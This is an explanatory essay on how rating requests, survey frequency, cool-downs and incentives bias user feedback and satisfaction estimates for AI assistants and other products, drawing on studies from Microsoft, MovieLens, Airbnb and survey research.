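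This evidence doesn't show whether a rating request raises or lowers trust in an assistant, because Honeycutt and colleagues' comparison condition had people mark images right or wrong, which takes about as much effort as giving a thumbs-up. Their results are more relevant to the follow-up to a thumbs-down, where the user has to pick a category or explain what went wrong. That extra work might lower a user's opinion of the assistant, particularly when the fault is a plain error, but the evidence comes from one research team and was weaker in its second experiment.

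A safer inference is that what people believe their feedback will be used for can change the feedback they give. Two research teams found this with very different tasks, and in both cases a short message was enough to produce the effect. ChatGPT's side-by-side comparison has included a message that users are giving feedback on a new version, which invites them to think about what the product should become. Claude Code's session survey asks only how the session is going, and Anthropic says it doesn't train on the replies.

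Suppose a user asks an assistant to criticize her job application, and the reply is harsh but useful. She might give it five out of five if she is asked how helpful it was. But if she thinks her rating will train the model, she might give the reply a thumbs-down because she wouldn't want the assistant to speak that way to a less confident applicant. Both ratings would be sincere, but only the first would measure how much the reply helped her.

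## What repeated requests do to later ratings and unprompted feedback

Products that ask for ratings usually ask more than once. A user who closes a pop-up on Monday may close Friday's without reading it, or give whatever answer takes the fewest clicks. She may also stop pressing the thumbs buttons because she assumes the company will ask when it wants her opinion. In the notation used earlier, *A* on Monday can change *R* and *F* on Friday, so Friday's rating may partly reflect how often the company asks.

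### A star survey after video meetings

*Meeting effectiveness and inclusiveness* (Hosseinkashi, Pool and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey that researchers at Microsoft built into video-meeting software. After randomly selected meetings, the software asked all attendees to rate how effective the meeting had been and how included they had felt, each from one to five stars. People could cancel the survey, and it closed by itself after 30 seconds.

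In the data from Microsoft and five other companies, 82% of effectiveness ratings and 86% of inclusion ratings were five stars. The researchers suspected that many people were clicking five stars regardless of how the meeting had gone. They ran two randomized experiments on Microsoft staff to test whether a different design would produce fewer perfect ratings, meaning five stars on both questions.

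The first experiment ran for six weeks with about 8,000 people, who received the survey after 10% of their meetings. One group got the original two-page version. Anyone in that group who gave less than five stars saw a second page with a text box and 13 possible improvements to select from. The other group got only the first page. The one-page survey produced a significantly smaller share of perfect ratings.

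The second experiment ran for two weeks with 4,600 people and varied how often the survey appeared. Three groups received it after 1%, 5% or 15% of meetings, with no cool-down period. A fourth group had a 15% rate and a seven-day cool-down, during which nobody could see the survey again. This group gave the smallest share of perfect ratings, and Hosseinkashi and colleagues concluded that asking often without a cool-down can push ratings toward the top of the scale. For both experiments they report the direction of the change but not its size. They then used the one-page survey with a 10% rate and a seven-day cool-down.

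The researchers give a number only for their third analysis, which was observational. As the survey stayed in use, the share of four- and five-star ratings rose and fewer people responded. The researchers suspected fatigue, so they grouped ratings by the time since the person had last seen the survey. They compared people who had seen it a similar number of times. The share of perfect ratings was 1.6% lower once seven days had passed.

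### Whether fewer perfect ratings mean better data

Hosseinkashi and colleagues treat a wider spread of ratings as a sign of better data, which is plausible for the one-page survey. Five stars ended the two-page survey immediately, while four stars led to more questions, so people had a reason to round up. Bach and Eckman (2018) explain in *Motivated misreporting in web panels* that people learn to answer "No" to questions that would otherwise lead to follow-ups. If that happened here, the shorter survey removed a reason to give five stars. We could then learn little about fatigue from the result, but a lot about products that ask for an explanation only after a bad rating.

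The result for the cool-down is harder to interpret. If everyone attended 20 meetings a week, then over two weeks a person would see the survey an average of 0.4 times in the 1% group, six times in the 15% group, and a little under twice in the cool-down group. If seeing the survey more often makes people more likely to give perfect ratings, those ratings should have been least common in the 1% group, but they were least common in the cool-down group. This may be due to chance, since the 1% group would have produced few ratings in two weeks.

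Alternatively, the cool-down may have changed whose ratings the researchers collected. People with many meetings could otherwise rate again and again, but a cool-down limits them to one or two ratings each in a fortnight. Hosseinkashi and colleagues found that people were more likely to give five stars on days when they had more meetings. A cool-down could therefore lower the share of five-star ratings without changing how anyone rates.

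Selection could also explain the rise in high ratings over time. If 200 people answer a survey and 160 give five stars, the five-star share is 80%. If 20 of the other 40 then get tired of answering and stop, the share rises to 89%, although nobody has changed their score.

The researchers also discarded surveys that people completed in under four seconds, which lowered the share of perfect ratings by 14 percentage points, a much larger change than the one they found after seven days. This filter surely removed some careless answers, but it may also have removed satisfied people, because someone who has just left a good meeting can sincerely click five stars twice in three seconds, while someone with mixed feelings needs longer. Hurry doesn't seem to cause perfect ratings in any simple way, since people whose next meeting began within five minutes gave lower ratings than others.

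In a separate email experiment with 2,000 employees, the researchers replaced the stars with labels running from "Not Effective" to "Very Effective". They measured the spread of the answers by their entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of people who choose option *i*. Entropy is zero when everyone gives the same answer and highest when all the options are equally popular. The labels raised it from 1.44 to 2.07 bits for effectiveness, which the researchers describe as an increase in information. But more varied answers aren't necessarily more accurate. With five options, people who clicked at random would reach the maximum entropy of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits.

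A better test would compare ratings with the faults the software already records, such as dropped calls. In the main data, meetings with such a fault had about half the odds of a good rating for inclusion. If a new survey design improves the data, the gap between ratings of faulty and faultless calls should widen. An AI company could make the same comparison between coding sessions whose final tests passed and those whose final tests failed.

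### What repeated interviews do to people

Survey researchers have long worried about similar effects in panels, which are groups of people who answer a series of surveys over months or years. They use the term panel conditioning for changes that repeated participation causes in people's behavior or in how they report it.

*Feeling Observed?* (Stephan, Hetschko and colleagues, 2025), one of the most demanding tests, examined the behavior of Germans who had registered as job seekers and were willing to join a monthly survey on a phone app. The researchers let 1,526 of them take part and randomly excluded 804. On up to eight days a month, participants spent about five minutes answering questions, including whether they had looked for work. Every three months, the researchers also invited them to send in hair samples for a stress test.

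Government records showed no average effect on participants' employment over the following year. The records did not depend on survey answers, so changes in reporting could not distort this result. The researchers then tried a cheaper method, comparing participants with 63,740 people who had ignored the invitation and adjusting for many known differences, but this comparison would have misled them about the survey's effect.

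The null result doesn't rule out a small effect. With groups of this size, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a standardized mean difference of about 0.12, and the question-behavior effect outside the laboratory is probably smaller than that. Unlike giving a rating, which depends only on the user, finding a job also depends on employers.

Non-randomized estimates can be fragile. Bach and Eckman (2017), in *Does participating in a panel survey change respondents' labor market behavior?*, reported that joining another German panel made people less likely to enter government employment programs. The published version, *Participating in a panel survey changes respondents' labour market behaviour* (2018), found that it made them more likely to. Both versions used instrumental variables, estimating the effect of taking part from the random choice of whom to invite. The reversal is a good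 reason not to put much weight on either estimate.

Evidence is also mixed on whether people take more shortcuts when answering surveys over time. Kraemer, a survey methodologist at the GESIS institute in Germany, notes that only a few studies have tracked this. Some found that people increasingly gave the same answer to every question or avoided follow-up questions, while others found no significant change. A company should check for these habits in its own data instead of assuming that every regular user develops them.

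### Cool-downs and platform limits

*Scalable Online Survey Framework* (Duan, Weng and colleagues, 2019) describes randomized tests at the professional network LinkedIn that compared app users who could see a survey with users who could not. The tests showed "consistent short-term business metric drops", which disappeared in the medium and long term when LinkedIn left enough time between surveys. The paper does not report which metrics fell or by how much. Some of the loss may have occurred simply because the survey took the place of an article or advertisement.

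LinkedIn waits at least 30 days before emailing a member another survey and 90 days before repeating the same one. But a cool-down like this can make the sample less representative. Suppose a company asks a random 5% of eligible visitors for a rating each day, then waits 90 days before asking the same person again. A daily visitor waits 20 days on average for a request and is then ineligible for 90, so he is eligible on only about 18% of his visits. Someone who visits once a month is eligible on about 87% of hers. Frequent visitors will therefore make up a smaller share of the people asked on a given day than of the people using the product that day.

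Duan and colleagues avoid this by dividing all members at random into many groups and surveying one group at a time. The cool-down has passed by the time a group's turn comes again, so earlier visits no longer affect who is eligible, and each day's sample is comparable with the previous day's.

Phone platforms limit how often apps can ask for public reviews. Apple's *Requesting App Store reviews* says the system shows a person the review prompt at most three times in 365 days, and that people can turn such prompts off. Apple's design guidelines, quoted by Gruber (2026), suggest leaving at least a week or two between requests and warn that repeated requests "may even negatively influence people's opinion of your app". The cap may not always work. In a post on Apple's developer forum, *requestReview() prompting repeatedly*, a developer said that one user got the prompt roughly every day, even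 after leaving a rating.

Google also limits rating requests in its Play store but does not publish the quota. It says only that a second request within a month might not appear. It forbids apps from asking questions such as "Do you like the app?" before the rating card, because developers could otherwise use the answers to send only satisfied users to the store.

Apple's advice on timing can have a similar effect by accident. Apple recommends asking after someone has successfully completed a series of steps, and its sample code waits until they have done so at least four times. This avoids interrupting people, but ratings then come mostly from people for whom the app has just worked.

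These caps apply to the stores' own review prompts, so a company that builds a rating request into an AI assistant has to choose its own limit. Asking too often may reduce users' goodwill as well as the accuracy of their ratings. Rimtailing (2017), a blog for retailers, summarizes research on why customers resent recurring surveys. Frequent customers wonder whether the company has used the answers they already gave, and occasional customers suspect the survey is a trick to sell them something.

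### Fewer tags from people who were asked for them

Requests can also affect the feedback people give unprompted. *Precision CrowdSourcing* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2016) tested this on MovieLens, where users can label films at any time with short descriptive tags that help others search. More than 60% of users had never added one.

The researchers showed 2,978 users a pop-up asking for three tags for a film they had already rated. Nobody saw it more than once a week or more than four times in total. A randomly chosen control group of 137 users never saw it. Users fulfilled 26.4% of the requests.

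| Average over each group | Asked | Never asked |
|---|---|---|
| Tags given in the pop-up, per user | 1.17 | none |
| Unprompted tags per user, first two months | 1.21 | 2.08 |
| Share of users who gave any unprompted tags, first two months | 12.3% | 8.8% |
| Unprompted tags per user who gave any, first two months | 9.9 | 23.6 |
| Unprompted tags per user, next two months | 0.28 | 0.34 |

Asking increased the total number of tags. Zhao and colleagues report an average of 2.92 per user over four months in the asked group and 2.31 in the control group. These totals don't match the table, whose rows add up to 2.66 and 2.42, so the gain may have been closer to 0.24 tags per user than 0.61. In the table, the pop-up collected 1.17 tags per user but reduced unprompted tags by 0.93. If those figures are right, about four-fifths of the tags it collected replaced ones that users would have given anyway.

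That estimate is very uncertain because the control group was small. Only about 12 of its 137 members gave any unprompted tags in the first two months. In a group of that size, the gap between 2.08 and 1.21 amounts to about 119 tags, which one very active user could give. The reported *p*-value for the gap is 0.058.

Their much stronger result, the fall from an average of 23.6 tags to 9.9, includes only people who gave at least one. The pop-up may have prompted some newcomers to add a tag or two, which would lower the average even if the regulars tagged as much as before. But if the extra 3.5% of users had given one tag each, the average would have fallen only to about 17, so newcomers alone can't explain the drop.

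The groups shown different wordings of the request were larger, with roughly a thousand users each. People fulfilled 31.1% of requests that appealed to them to help MovieLens, compared with 21.5% of neutral requests. But people who saw that appeal gave fewer unprompted tags over the next two months (0.94 against 1.27, *p* = 0.026). An appeal to help other users also increased compliance, to 26.3%, without reducing unprompted tagging. Whether a request displaces unprompted tagging may therefore depend on what it leads people to think their contribution is for.

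Zhao and colleagues suggest several reasons for the displacement. A request may turn something people did for fun into work. It may also make them assume many others are contributing, or that the site will ask when it needs more tags. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Asking made no significant difference to how often people logged in over four months. However, only 32.1% of users who saw the pop-up immediately after logging in came back often enough to receive all four requests, while 52.5% of the control group came back that often. The researchers take this as a sign that asking too early can drive people away. The average number of logins might not show such a loss if a few very frequent visitors account for most logins.

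Among users who returned often enough, those who had seen the pop-up gave more unprompted tags on average than those who had not (5.63 against 3.10). The pop-up may have driven off less committed users and left the keenest, which would explain the apparent conflict with the main result. Multiplying each average by the share of users who returned gives almost the same number of tags per original user, about 1.8 in the pop-up group and 1.6 in the control group.

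People's first response also predicted their later ones. Those who fulfilled the first request fulfilled 36.4% of later ones, compared with 13.0% for those who did not. Dismissing one pop-up may make it easier to dismiss the next, but the gap could also exist because people who dislike such requests would refuse both.

### A thumbs button beside a pop-up

Many AI assistants have thumbs buttons and also show rating requests. If the MovieLens result carries over, adding a pop-up request would lead users to click the buttons less, and the company could mistake that drop for a change in quality.

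Suppose 10,000 answers normally get 20 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down, so 40% of the ratings are positive. The company then adds a session survey. Half the people who would have pressed thumbs-down save their complaint for the survey, while 18 of the 20 satisfied people still press thumbs-up. Now 18 of 33 ratings are positive, or 55%, although the answers are no better. If the company released a new model in the same week, it would probably credit the model for the increase.

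The company would also lose detail, because a low score for a session could refer to any of 30 answers, while a thumbs-down identifies the one that went wrong. Users would never report some of the complaints they had saved for the survey, because it might not appear until weeks later, when they have forgotten the problem.

Displacement may be weaker for thumbs than for tags. Tagging a film helps other users and can wait, while a thumbs-down is often an immediate reaction to a bad answer. A pop-up could even lead people to use the buttons more by showing them that the company wants feedback. The share of MovieLens users who gave any unprompted tags was higher in the asked group, though the difference was not statistically significant, and many ChatGPT users who gave no feedback did not know they could.

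A company can tell which effect is larger by comparing button use between people it asks and a group it never asks. It should count presses per user in each group, including users who never press, to avoid the problem with the MovieLens average, which covered only taggers. It should also run the comparison for several months. On MovieLens, the gap in unprompted tags had mostly closed after two months, but users received at most four requests. An assistant with a 30-day cool-down would keep asking, so button use might never return to its earlier level.

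## Why ratings can seem to predict behavior better than they do

Companies often justify a rating by showing that it predicts whether users come back. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this at Meta when choosing which reaction to train its chatbot on. They compared new users' reactions on the first day with whether they were active on days 8 to 14, adjusting for differences such as the number of prompts. Users whose rate of heart reactions was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in the thumbs-up rate went with 5% higher odds, and in the thumbs-down rate with 7% lower odds. If 30% of users normally stay, those odds correspond to retention rates of 31.6%, 31.0% and 28.5%. They chose the heart partly because of this result.

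Meta's users gave these reactions unprompted. When a company asks for ratings, they may predict retention partly because answering changes what users do next.

### How an answer can make itself come true

Feldman and Lynch (1988) argued in *Self-Generated Validity and Other Effects of Measurement* that people often have no opinion in memory when a survey asks for one, so they form it on the spot. They may later rely on that answer when they respond to other questions or decide what to do, provided it comes to mind easily and seems more relevant than anything else they can recall. Asking for an attitude can therefore create an extra link between the stated attitude and later behavior, which Feldman and Lynch named self-generated validity.

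A small model shows how large the extra link can be. Let *T* be a user's attitude toward an assistant, and *u* be everything else that affects the rating, such as the user's mood. *T* and *u* are unrelated, and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The rating is *F* = *T* + *u*. Without a survey, later behavior is *Y* = 0.3*T* + *e*, where *e* is all other influences on behavior and also has a variance of 1. Suppose that giving the rating adds 0.1*F* to behavior.

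| | Rating has no effect | Rating adds 0.1*F* |
|---|---|---|
| Later behavior, *Y* | 0.3*T* + *e* | 0.4*T* + 0.1*u* + *e* |
| Average of *Y* | 0 | 0 |
| Variance of *Y* | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Covariance of *F* and *Y* | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Correlation of *F* and *Y* | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances. The variance of *F* is 2, so the first correlation is 0.3/√(2 × 1.09) and the second is 0.5/√(2 × 1.17). The rating accounts for 4% of the variation in behavior in the first case and 11% in the second, although the company has learned nothing new about its users from the survey.

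Part of the increase comes from *u*. If a user gives five stars because she is in a good mood, and giving that rating later leads her to return, then a mood unrelated to the assistant has contributed to her return.

The effects on satisfied and dissatisfied users cancel out, so average behavior doesn't change. Even a perfect experiment could find that a company's survey has no effect on average retention while the survey badly inflates the link between ratings and retention. So the small average effects of questions on behavior don't rule out a large amount of self-generated validity.

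### Why the company needs users it did not ask

The company can't detect the problem from surveyed users' ratings and later behavior. Suppose that asking has no effect and attitudes matter more, so that *Y* = 0.5*T* + *e*, where *e* has a variance of 0.92. The variance of *Y* is then 0.25 + 0.92 = 1.17, and its covariance with the rating is 0.5. Both figures match the last column of the table, so if the variables follow a normal distribution, the company's records would look the same whether or not asking had an effect.

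If a better product raised everyone's attitude by one unit, behavior among users who never saw the survey would rise by 0.3 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. A company that mistook the first case for the second would expect two-thirds more benefit than it got.

Users the company did not ask can settle the matter, but they have no ratings to compare with their behavior. Pierre Chandon, Vicki Morwitz and Werner Reinartz found a way around this in *Do Intentions Really Predict Behavior?* (2005), which compared surveyed and unsurveyed customers in three large field studies of purchase intentions. Heij and Franses (2006), in *Prediction beyond the Survey Sample*, set out the method step by step. In the letters used above, with *S* equal to 1 for surveyed customers and 0 for the rest, the model is:

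*Y* = *α* + *β*₁*T* + *β*₂*S* + *β*₃(*T* × *S*) + *e*

Here *T* is the customer's intention before any survey, and *β*₁ is its normal effect on purchases. *β*₂ is any change the survey makes equally to everyone's purchases, and *β*₃ is self-generated validity, the amount by which the survey strengthens the effect of intentions. In the worked example, *β*₁ is 0.3, *β*₂ is zero and *β*₃ is 0.1.

Nobody can observe *T*, so Chandon and colleagues estimated it in two stages. First, they used the surveyed customers to work out how stated intentions depend on facts recorded for everyone, such as past purchases, and used that formula to predict the intentions of every customer in both groups. Then they tested whether predicted intentions were more closely linked to purchases in the surveyed group than in the unsurveyed group. Using predictions for both groups also removes the random part of people's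 answers, which would otherwise bias the estimates.

On average, the correlation between intentions and purchases was 58% higher among surveyed customers than among similar unsurveyed customers. For example, a correlation of 0.30 would become 0.47. In one of the three studies, the survey's whole effect came from strengthening existing intentions.

The 58% figure is for the underlying intention, and the correlation between a raw survey answer and behavior could be inflated even more. In the worked example, the correlation with behavior rises by 29% for *T*, from 0.29 to 0.37, and by 61% for the rating. For *T*'s correlation to rise by 58%, giving the rating would have to add about 0.22*F* to behavior. The rating's correlation with behavior would then more than double, from 0.20 to 0.46.

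### Weak points in the method

The two-stage method depends on how well the recorded facts predict what people say. A company that knows little about its users will predict nearly the same attitude for everyone, so it can't tell whether the survey strengthened the link. Heij and Franses also point out that the second stage treats the predictions as exact, which can understate the uncertainty in the results, and that the method is unreliable when the outcome is a yes-or-no purchase, as it often is. They propose a probit model, which estimates the probability of a yes, with the errors from the first stage as an extra variable.

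Selection can also produce the same pattern as self-generated validity. If the surveyed group contains only people who agreed to answer, they may have firm opinions that they would have acted on anyway. Heij and Franses reduced this problem in two Dutch supermarkets by comparing two groups of shoppers who had all agreed to be interviewed. They questioned one group on the way in and the control group only on the way out, when the questions could no longer affect what they bought.

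However, their results can't show how large the effect is. Only 39 of the 360 shoppers bought the convenience foods, so the researchers added seven copies of each buyer's data to illustrate how the method would work with more purchases. The interviewers had also mentioned good or bad points about the foods, which could itself have changed what shoppers bought. An AI company could use the same design without these faults, for example by asking some users about a session straight away and others only after they had returned or stayed away for a week. But the second group's ratings might reflect what they had done since the session.

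Chandon and colleagues' estimate is the best available evidence on the size of the effect, but it may not apply to AI products. They studied intentions to buy, and someone who says she will buy something has a specific statement to follow through on, whereas a user who gives an answer four stars hasn't said she will come back.

### Members who forecast their own ratings

Without an unsurveyed group, researchers have to look for signs of self-generated validity indirectly. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) faced this problem in *You Know What You Will Like*, which used data from MovieLens. From March 2023 to May 2024, the MovieLens homepage asked members whether they had seen a particular film, and those who had not could forecast their rating. Members left 98.8% of the 3.0 million prompts unanswered. The rest produced 26,020 separate forecasts, and in 551 cases the member rated the film at least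 a day later.

The members' forecasts correlated at 0.69 with the later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the predictions of the site's own recommender. Other recommenders that Chen and colleagues trained on MovieLens ratings did better than the site's, at 0.54 to 0.59, but still worse than the members.

Members' forecasts may match their later ratings because members know their own taste. But someone who forecast four stars might give four stars later to stay consistent, or because the forecast shaped what she noticed in the film. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and tested for it in several ways. If members were repeating a remembered number, the match should weaken with time. The correlation was still 0.69 among ratings entered at least 30 days after the forecast. It was 0.59 among those entered at least 90 days after, but the correlation for one of the trained recommenders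 had also fallen, from 0.54 to 0.50.

Results on a second measure look more like the effect of fading memory. When a member later rated two films differently, the forecasts had put them in the right order 72% of the time. That fell to 56% when at least 90 days had passed, compared with 66% for the same recommender. Only 27 members had enough ratings for the 90-day comparison, so the drop may be due to chance.

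The most direct check used forecasts made after the rating. In 238 cases, a member forecast her rating for a film she said she had not seen but had in fact rated at least 30 days earlier, typically about four years earlier. These forecasts could not have influenced the old ratings, yet their correlation with them was still 0.67. Subtracting that from 0.69 suggests that making a forecast adds only about 0.02 to the correlation. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about −0.06 to 0.10 if every forecast were independent, but the true interval is wider because many members made several forecasts.

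The check is good evidence that members' forecasts contain knowledge of their taste, but the two sets of films were too different for it to show reliably how much the act of forecasting adds. The 238 films were older and had about twice as many ratings, and the members who forecast them were much heavier users of the site. Ratings of these films were also much easier for the site's own recommender to predict. It reached 0.69 on them, compared with 0.34 on the others. If they were also easier for members to predict, members' forecasts should have been more accurate on these films too. They weren't, so the act of forecasting could have had a larger effect on the main set.

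With other choices of films, forecasting appears to strengthen the link considerably or to weaken it, depending on the comparison. Most of the 238 came from a broad selection of well-known titles. In the main set, the 60 forecasts for films from that selection had a correlation of 0.84 with later ratings, 0.17 higher than in the check. But when the earlier rating was at least a year old, the correlation in the check was 0.79, 0.10 higher than in the whole main set.

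A member who has forgotten watching a film may still have a faint sense of having liked it, which would make her forecast in this check more accurate than one for a film she had never seen. Changes in taste over four years would make it less accurate, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

Members later rated only 2.1% of the films they had made forecasts about. The share was 10.2% for films they expected to give five stars and 0.6% for those they expected to give one. Some members may have watched a film because the question drew their attention to it. The 238 old ratings can't show whether this happened, because those members had rated the films long before the question appeared. Chen and colleagues suggest a field experiment that randomizes whether a site asks at all.

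### Platforms' evidence on retention

Social media and video platforms survey people about single items, with questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" So few people answer that the platforms train models to predict how everyone else would have answered. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop where staff from seven large platforms compared their experience. Several platforms said that the predictions of at least one such model correlated with long-term retention. Other surveys showed no such link, and the result depended on the wording of the question and the definition of retention. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of whether such predictions track retention.

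Self-generated validity is less of a concern for these predictions than for the survey answers, because most of the people whose answers are predicted never took a survey. But the predictions may track retention without measuring satisfaction well. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation in actual answers. The models also use what people watch, click and share as inputs, and people who do more of these things are more likely to stay anyway. A platform that tries several surveys and definitions of retention will also find some links by chance.

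The platforms' reports don't show whether the predictions add any information beyond those activity records, or whether the link with retention is stronger among people who answered a survey. They also don't show that raising predicted satisfaction would make people stay.

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compares survey answers with behavior on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. The platform asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" at the bottom of the screen on about 0.5% of views. Fewer than 2% of the people who see the question respond, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. People who chose "Satisfied" engaged more with that video than they did with videos on average, and people who chose "Dissatisfied" engaged less. Li and colleagues treat this as support for using the answers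 to train the recommender.

Someone who has just pressed "Satisfied" may keep watching or press "like" partly to be consistent, an effect called self-generated validity. Timing could also inflate the result for satisfied viewers, because the question appears only after seven seconds or half the video, while the average includes videos that people skipped at once. Timing can't explain why dissatisfied viewers engaged less than average, so the answers probably carry some information about satisfaction.

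Kuaishou could test for self-generated validity by withholding the question from a random half of the views that qualify for it. Its model can predict satisfaction for both halves, which is the first stage of Chandon and colleagues' method. Kuaishou could then check whether predicted satisfaction is more closely linked to later behavior in the half that was shown the question. Fewer than 2% of viewers answer, so even a strong effect on those who do would barely change the overall link, and the test would need a very large number of views.

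## Estimating quality from the few users who answer

If one or two users in a hundred answer a rating request, the company has to estimate what the others would have said. That is hard because both users' satisfaction and the way the company asks affect who answers.

In *The polarity of online reviews*, Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020) compiled more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. On most platforms, they found many very good ratings, some very bad ones and few in between. The degree of polarization depended on how selective customers were about what they reviewed.

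### Whom a reminder brings in

People with middling experiences may write fewer reviews because they have less they want to say, or because they forget sooner. Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin (2019), in *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?*, built a model to tell these explanations apart. Each day, a customer who has not yet written a review does so with probability *r*. A customer who doesn't write one drops the idea for good with probability *φ*. The chance of ever writing is then:

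*r* / (1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *φ*))

Suppose every customer has a 1% chance of writing a review each day (*r*), but each day 5% of those with extreme experiences and 10% of those with moderate ones forget about it. About 17% of the first group and 9% of the second will eventually write a review. A reminder prompts people who forgot, so it should add mostly moderate reviews. If moderate customers were instead less willing to write, a reminder should make the reviews more extreme.

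A large European travel site tested this by randomly varying whether customers got their first reminder one, two, five or nine days after a trip. The data covered 189,842 hotel bookings and 35,238 reviews on a six-point scale. The researchers counted scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 as extreme. On the first day after the trip, 55% of reviews were extreme in the group that got the reminder that day, compared with 61% in the groups that had not yet received it. Both very good and very bad ratings became less common, so the average barely changed in most comparisons. A company that tracked only its average rating could miss a large change in who was answering.

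Brandes and colleagues assume that the email changed who wrote reviews, not the score any one person gave. They could not check this directly because each customer gave only one rating. Among reviews with the same score, they found few consistent differences in the text, though reviews written after the email were shorter and more positive in tone.

Karaman (2021), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, avoided this problem. She studied 389,789 hotel guests who had privately scored their stay from 1 to 10. The hotel group then asked a random quarter of them to post a public review. The request came too late to affect the private scores, so she could see exactly whom it brought in. Her fitted model implies these chances of posting a review:

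| Private score | Not asked for a public review | Asked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 59% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 37% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 60% |

Guests who privately gave a 1 were more than six times as likely to post a review as those who gave a 7 when the hotels did not ask them to, but only 1.6 times as likely when the hotels did. Asking therefore made the mix of reviewers much more representative. But the average public rating was still higher than the average private score, by about the same amount whether or not the hotels asked.

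The two sets of public ratings also differed in how guests gave them. Guests who posted on their own initiative could see the hotel's existing average and tended to move their ratings toward it. Guests who had been asked got a form with the rating already filled in from their private score, rounded up so that a 7 out of 10 became four stars. Only about 2% of guests answer the private survey, so even the public ratings that best match its scores might not represent guests in general.

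### Paying for answers

Between 2014 and 2016, Airbnb ran an experiment on about 655,000 listings that had no reviews. If a guest had not left a review within about eight or nine days of checking out, Airbnb offered a $25 coupon for a review at a random half of the listings and sent an ordinary reminder for the rest. Fradkin and Holtz (2021), in *More Reviews May Not Help*, found that the coupon raised the share of stays with a review from 24.17% to 37.01%. The average rating fell from 4.48 stars to 4.41.

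If the coupon did not affect the ratings of guests who would have left a review anyway, the extra reviews must have averaged about 4.28 stars:

(37.01 × 4.41 − 24.17 × 4.48) / (37.01 − 24.17) ≈ 4.28

Fradkin and Holtz make that assumption. But the averages would be the same if the extra reviewers were like the usual ones and the coupon had lowered everyone's rating by 0.07 stars. Selection is the more natural explanation, because a gift seems more likely to make people generous than harsh. If the coupon did make them generous, the extra reviewers were even less satisfied than 4.28 suggests.

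Even with the coupon, 63% of stays got no review, and guests on those stays were more likely to have complained to customer service. The average for all stays was therefore probably below 4.41. Satisfied customers seem to be overrepresented in Airbnb reviews, whereas Morandi and Viswanathan expect dissatisfied users to be overrepresented in feedback on AI systems. A company therefore can't assume that a correction from one product will adjust ratings in the right direction for another.

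### Users who have already left

A survey of current users leaves out people who gave up on the product. Xiu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, worked out how much this could distort satisfaction with a voice assistant. Let *s* be the true share of satisfied users, and let Δ be how much less likely dissatisfied users are to return in the next period. If new and returning users keep the total roughly constant, their formula simplifies to:

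measured satisfaction = *s* / (1 − Δ(1 − *s*))

Suppose 60 of every 100 users are satisfied and Δ is 0.3. Then 12 of the 40 dissatisfied users (0.3 × 40) will be missing from the next survey, so measured satisfaction will be 60 out of 88, or 68%.

The value of 0.3 is an illustration. In data from about 14,000 users of a real assistant, the researchers estimated that an unhelpful response made people at most 3.2 percentage points less likely to have returned. The gap peaked after about a day and was no longer significant after about a week. If Δ were 0.032, a true rate of 60% would appear as 60.8%. General dissatisfaction probably drives away more people than one bad response does, so the real distortion could be larger, but the study doesn't show that it reaches eight points.

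People who stay also learn what to ask. At first, new users worded their requests in more unusual ways than existing users did, but the difference shrank over six months as some simplified their requests and others left. The assistant was nearly three times as likely to fail on unusual requests. Its success rate could therefore rise even if the assistant didn't improve, because users had stopped asking for things it couldn't do.

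### Giving rare answers more weight

Statisticians say ratings are missing at random if, among people who are alike in the facts on record, those who leave a rating would give the same ratings on average as those who don't. Ratings are missing not at random if, even among such people, the rating a person would give affects whether they leave one. Thumbs ratings are probably missing not at random, because people who ask a chatbot the same question on the same day may be more likely to rate the answer if it annoys them.

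The standard correction is inverse-propensity weighting, which weights each answer by one over the probability that the user would respond. Suppose a company asks 10,000 users whether they are satisfied, and 80% of them are. If 2% of satisfied users and 6% of dissatisfied users answer, the company receives 160 positive ratings and 120 negative ones. The raw average is 160/280, or 57%.

Each positive rating gets a weight of 1/0.02, or 50, because it stands for 50 satisfied users. Each negative rating gets a weight of 1/0.06, or about 16.7. The weighted totals are 8,000 satisfied and 2,000 dissatisfied users, which gives the correct satisfaction rate of 80%.

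However, the company doesn't know the 2% and 6% response rates, because to calculate them it would have to know how many of the silent users were satisfied. It knows only that 2.8% of all users answered, and weighting every rating by 1/0.028 leaves the average at 57%. In practice, analysts estimate each person's chance of answering from recorded facts, such as age or past use, which works only if the answers are missing at random.

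*Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) checks this kind of weighting against government records. The records cover the earnings and employment of everyone invited to a Norwegian survey about work during the pandemic, including those who never replied. The survey also randomly assigned people different chances of winning a prepaid card worth about $110.

Before the lockdown, respondents with no chance of winning the card earned 18% more than the population average, and those with the highest chances earned 30% more. The larger incentive raised the response rate from 45.7% to 51.6% but made the sample less representative. Weighting by age, gender, schooling and immigration status left substantial bias and made it worse for some outcomes.

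Incentives and reminder emails also changed the mix of respondents in opposite directions. Dutz and colleagues suggest that some people never saw the invitation, while others saw it and decided the reward was too small. A chatbot's silent users could include both groups, and a more visible pop-up would reach only those who hadn't noticed the old one.

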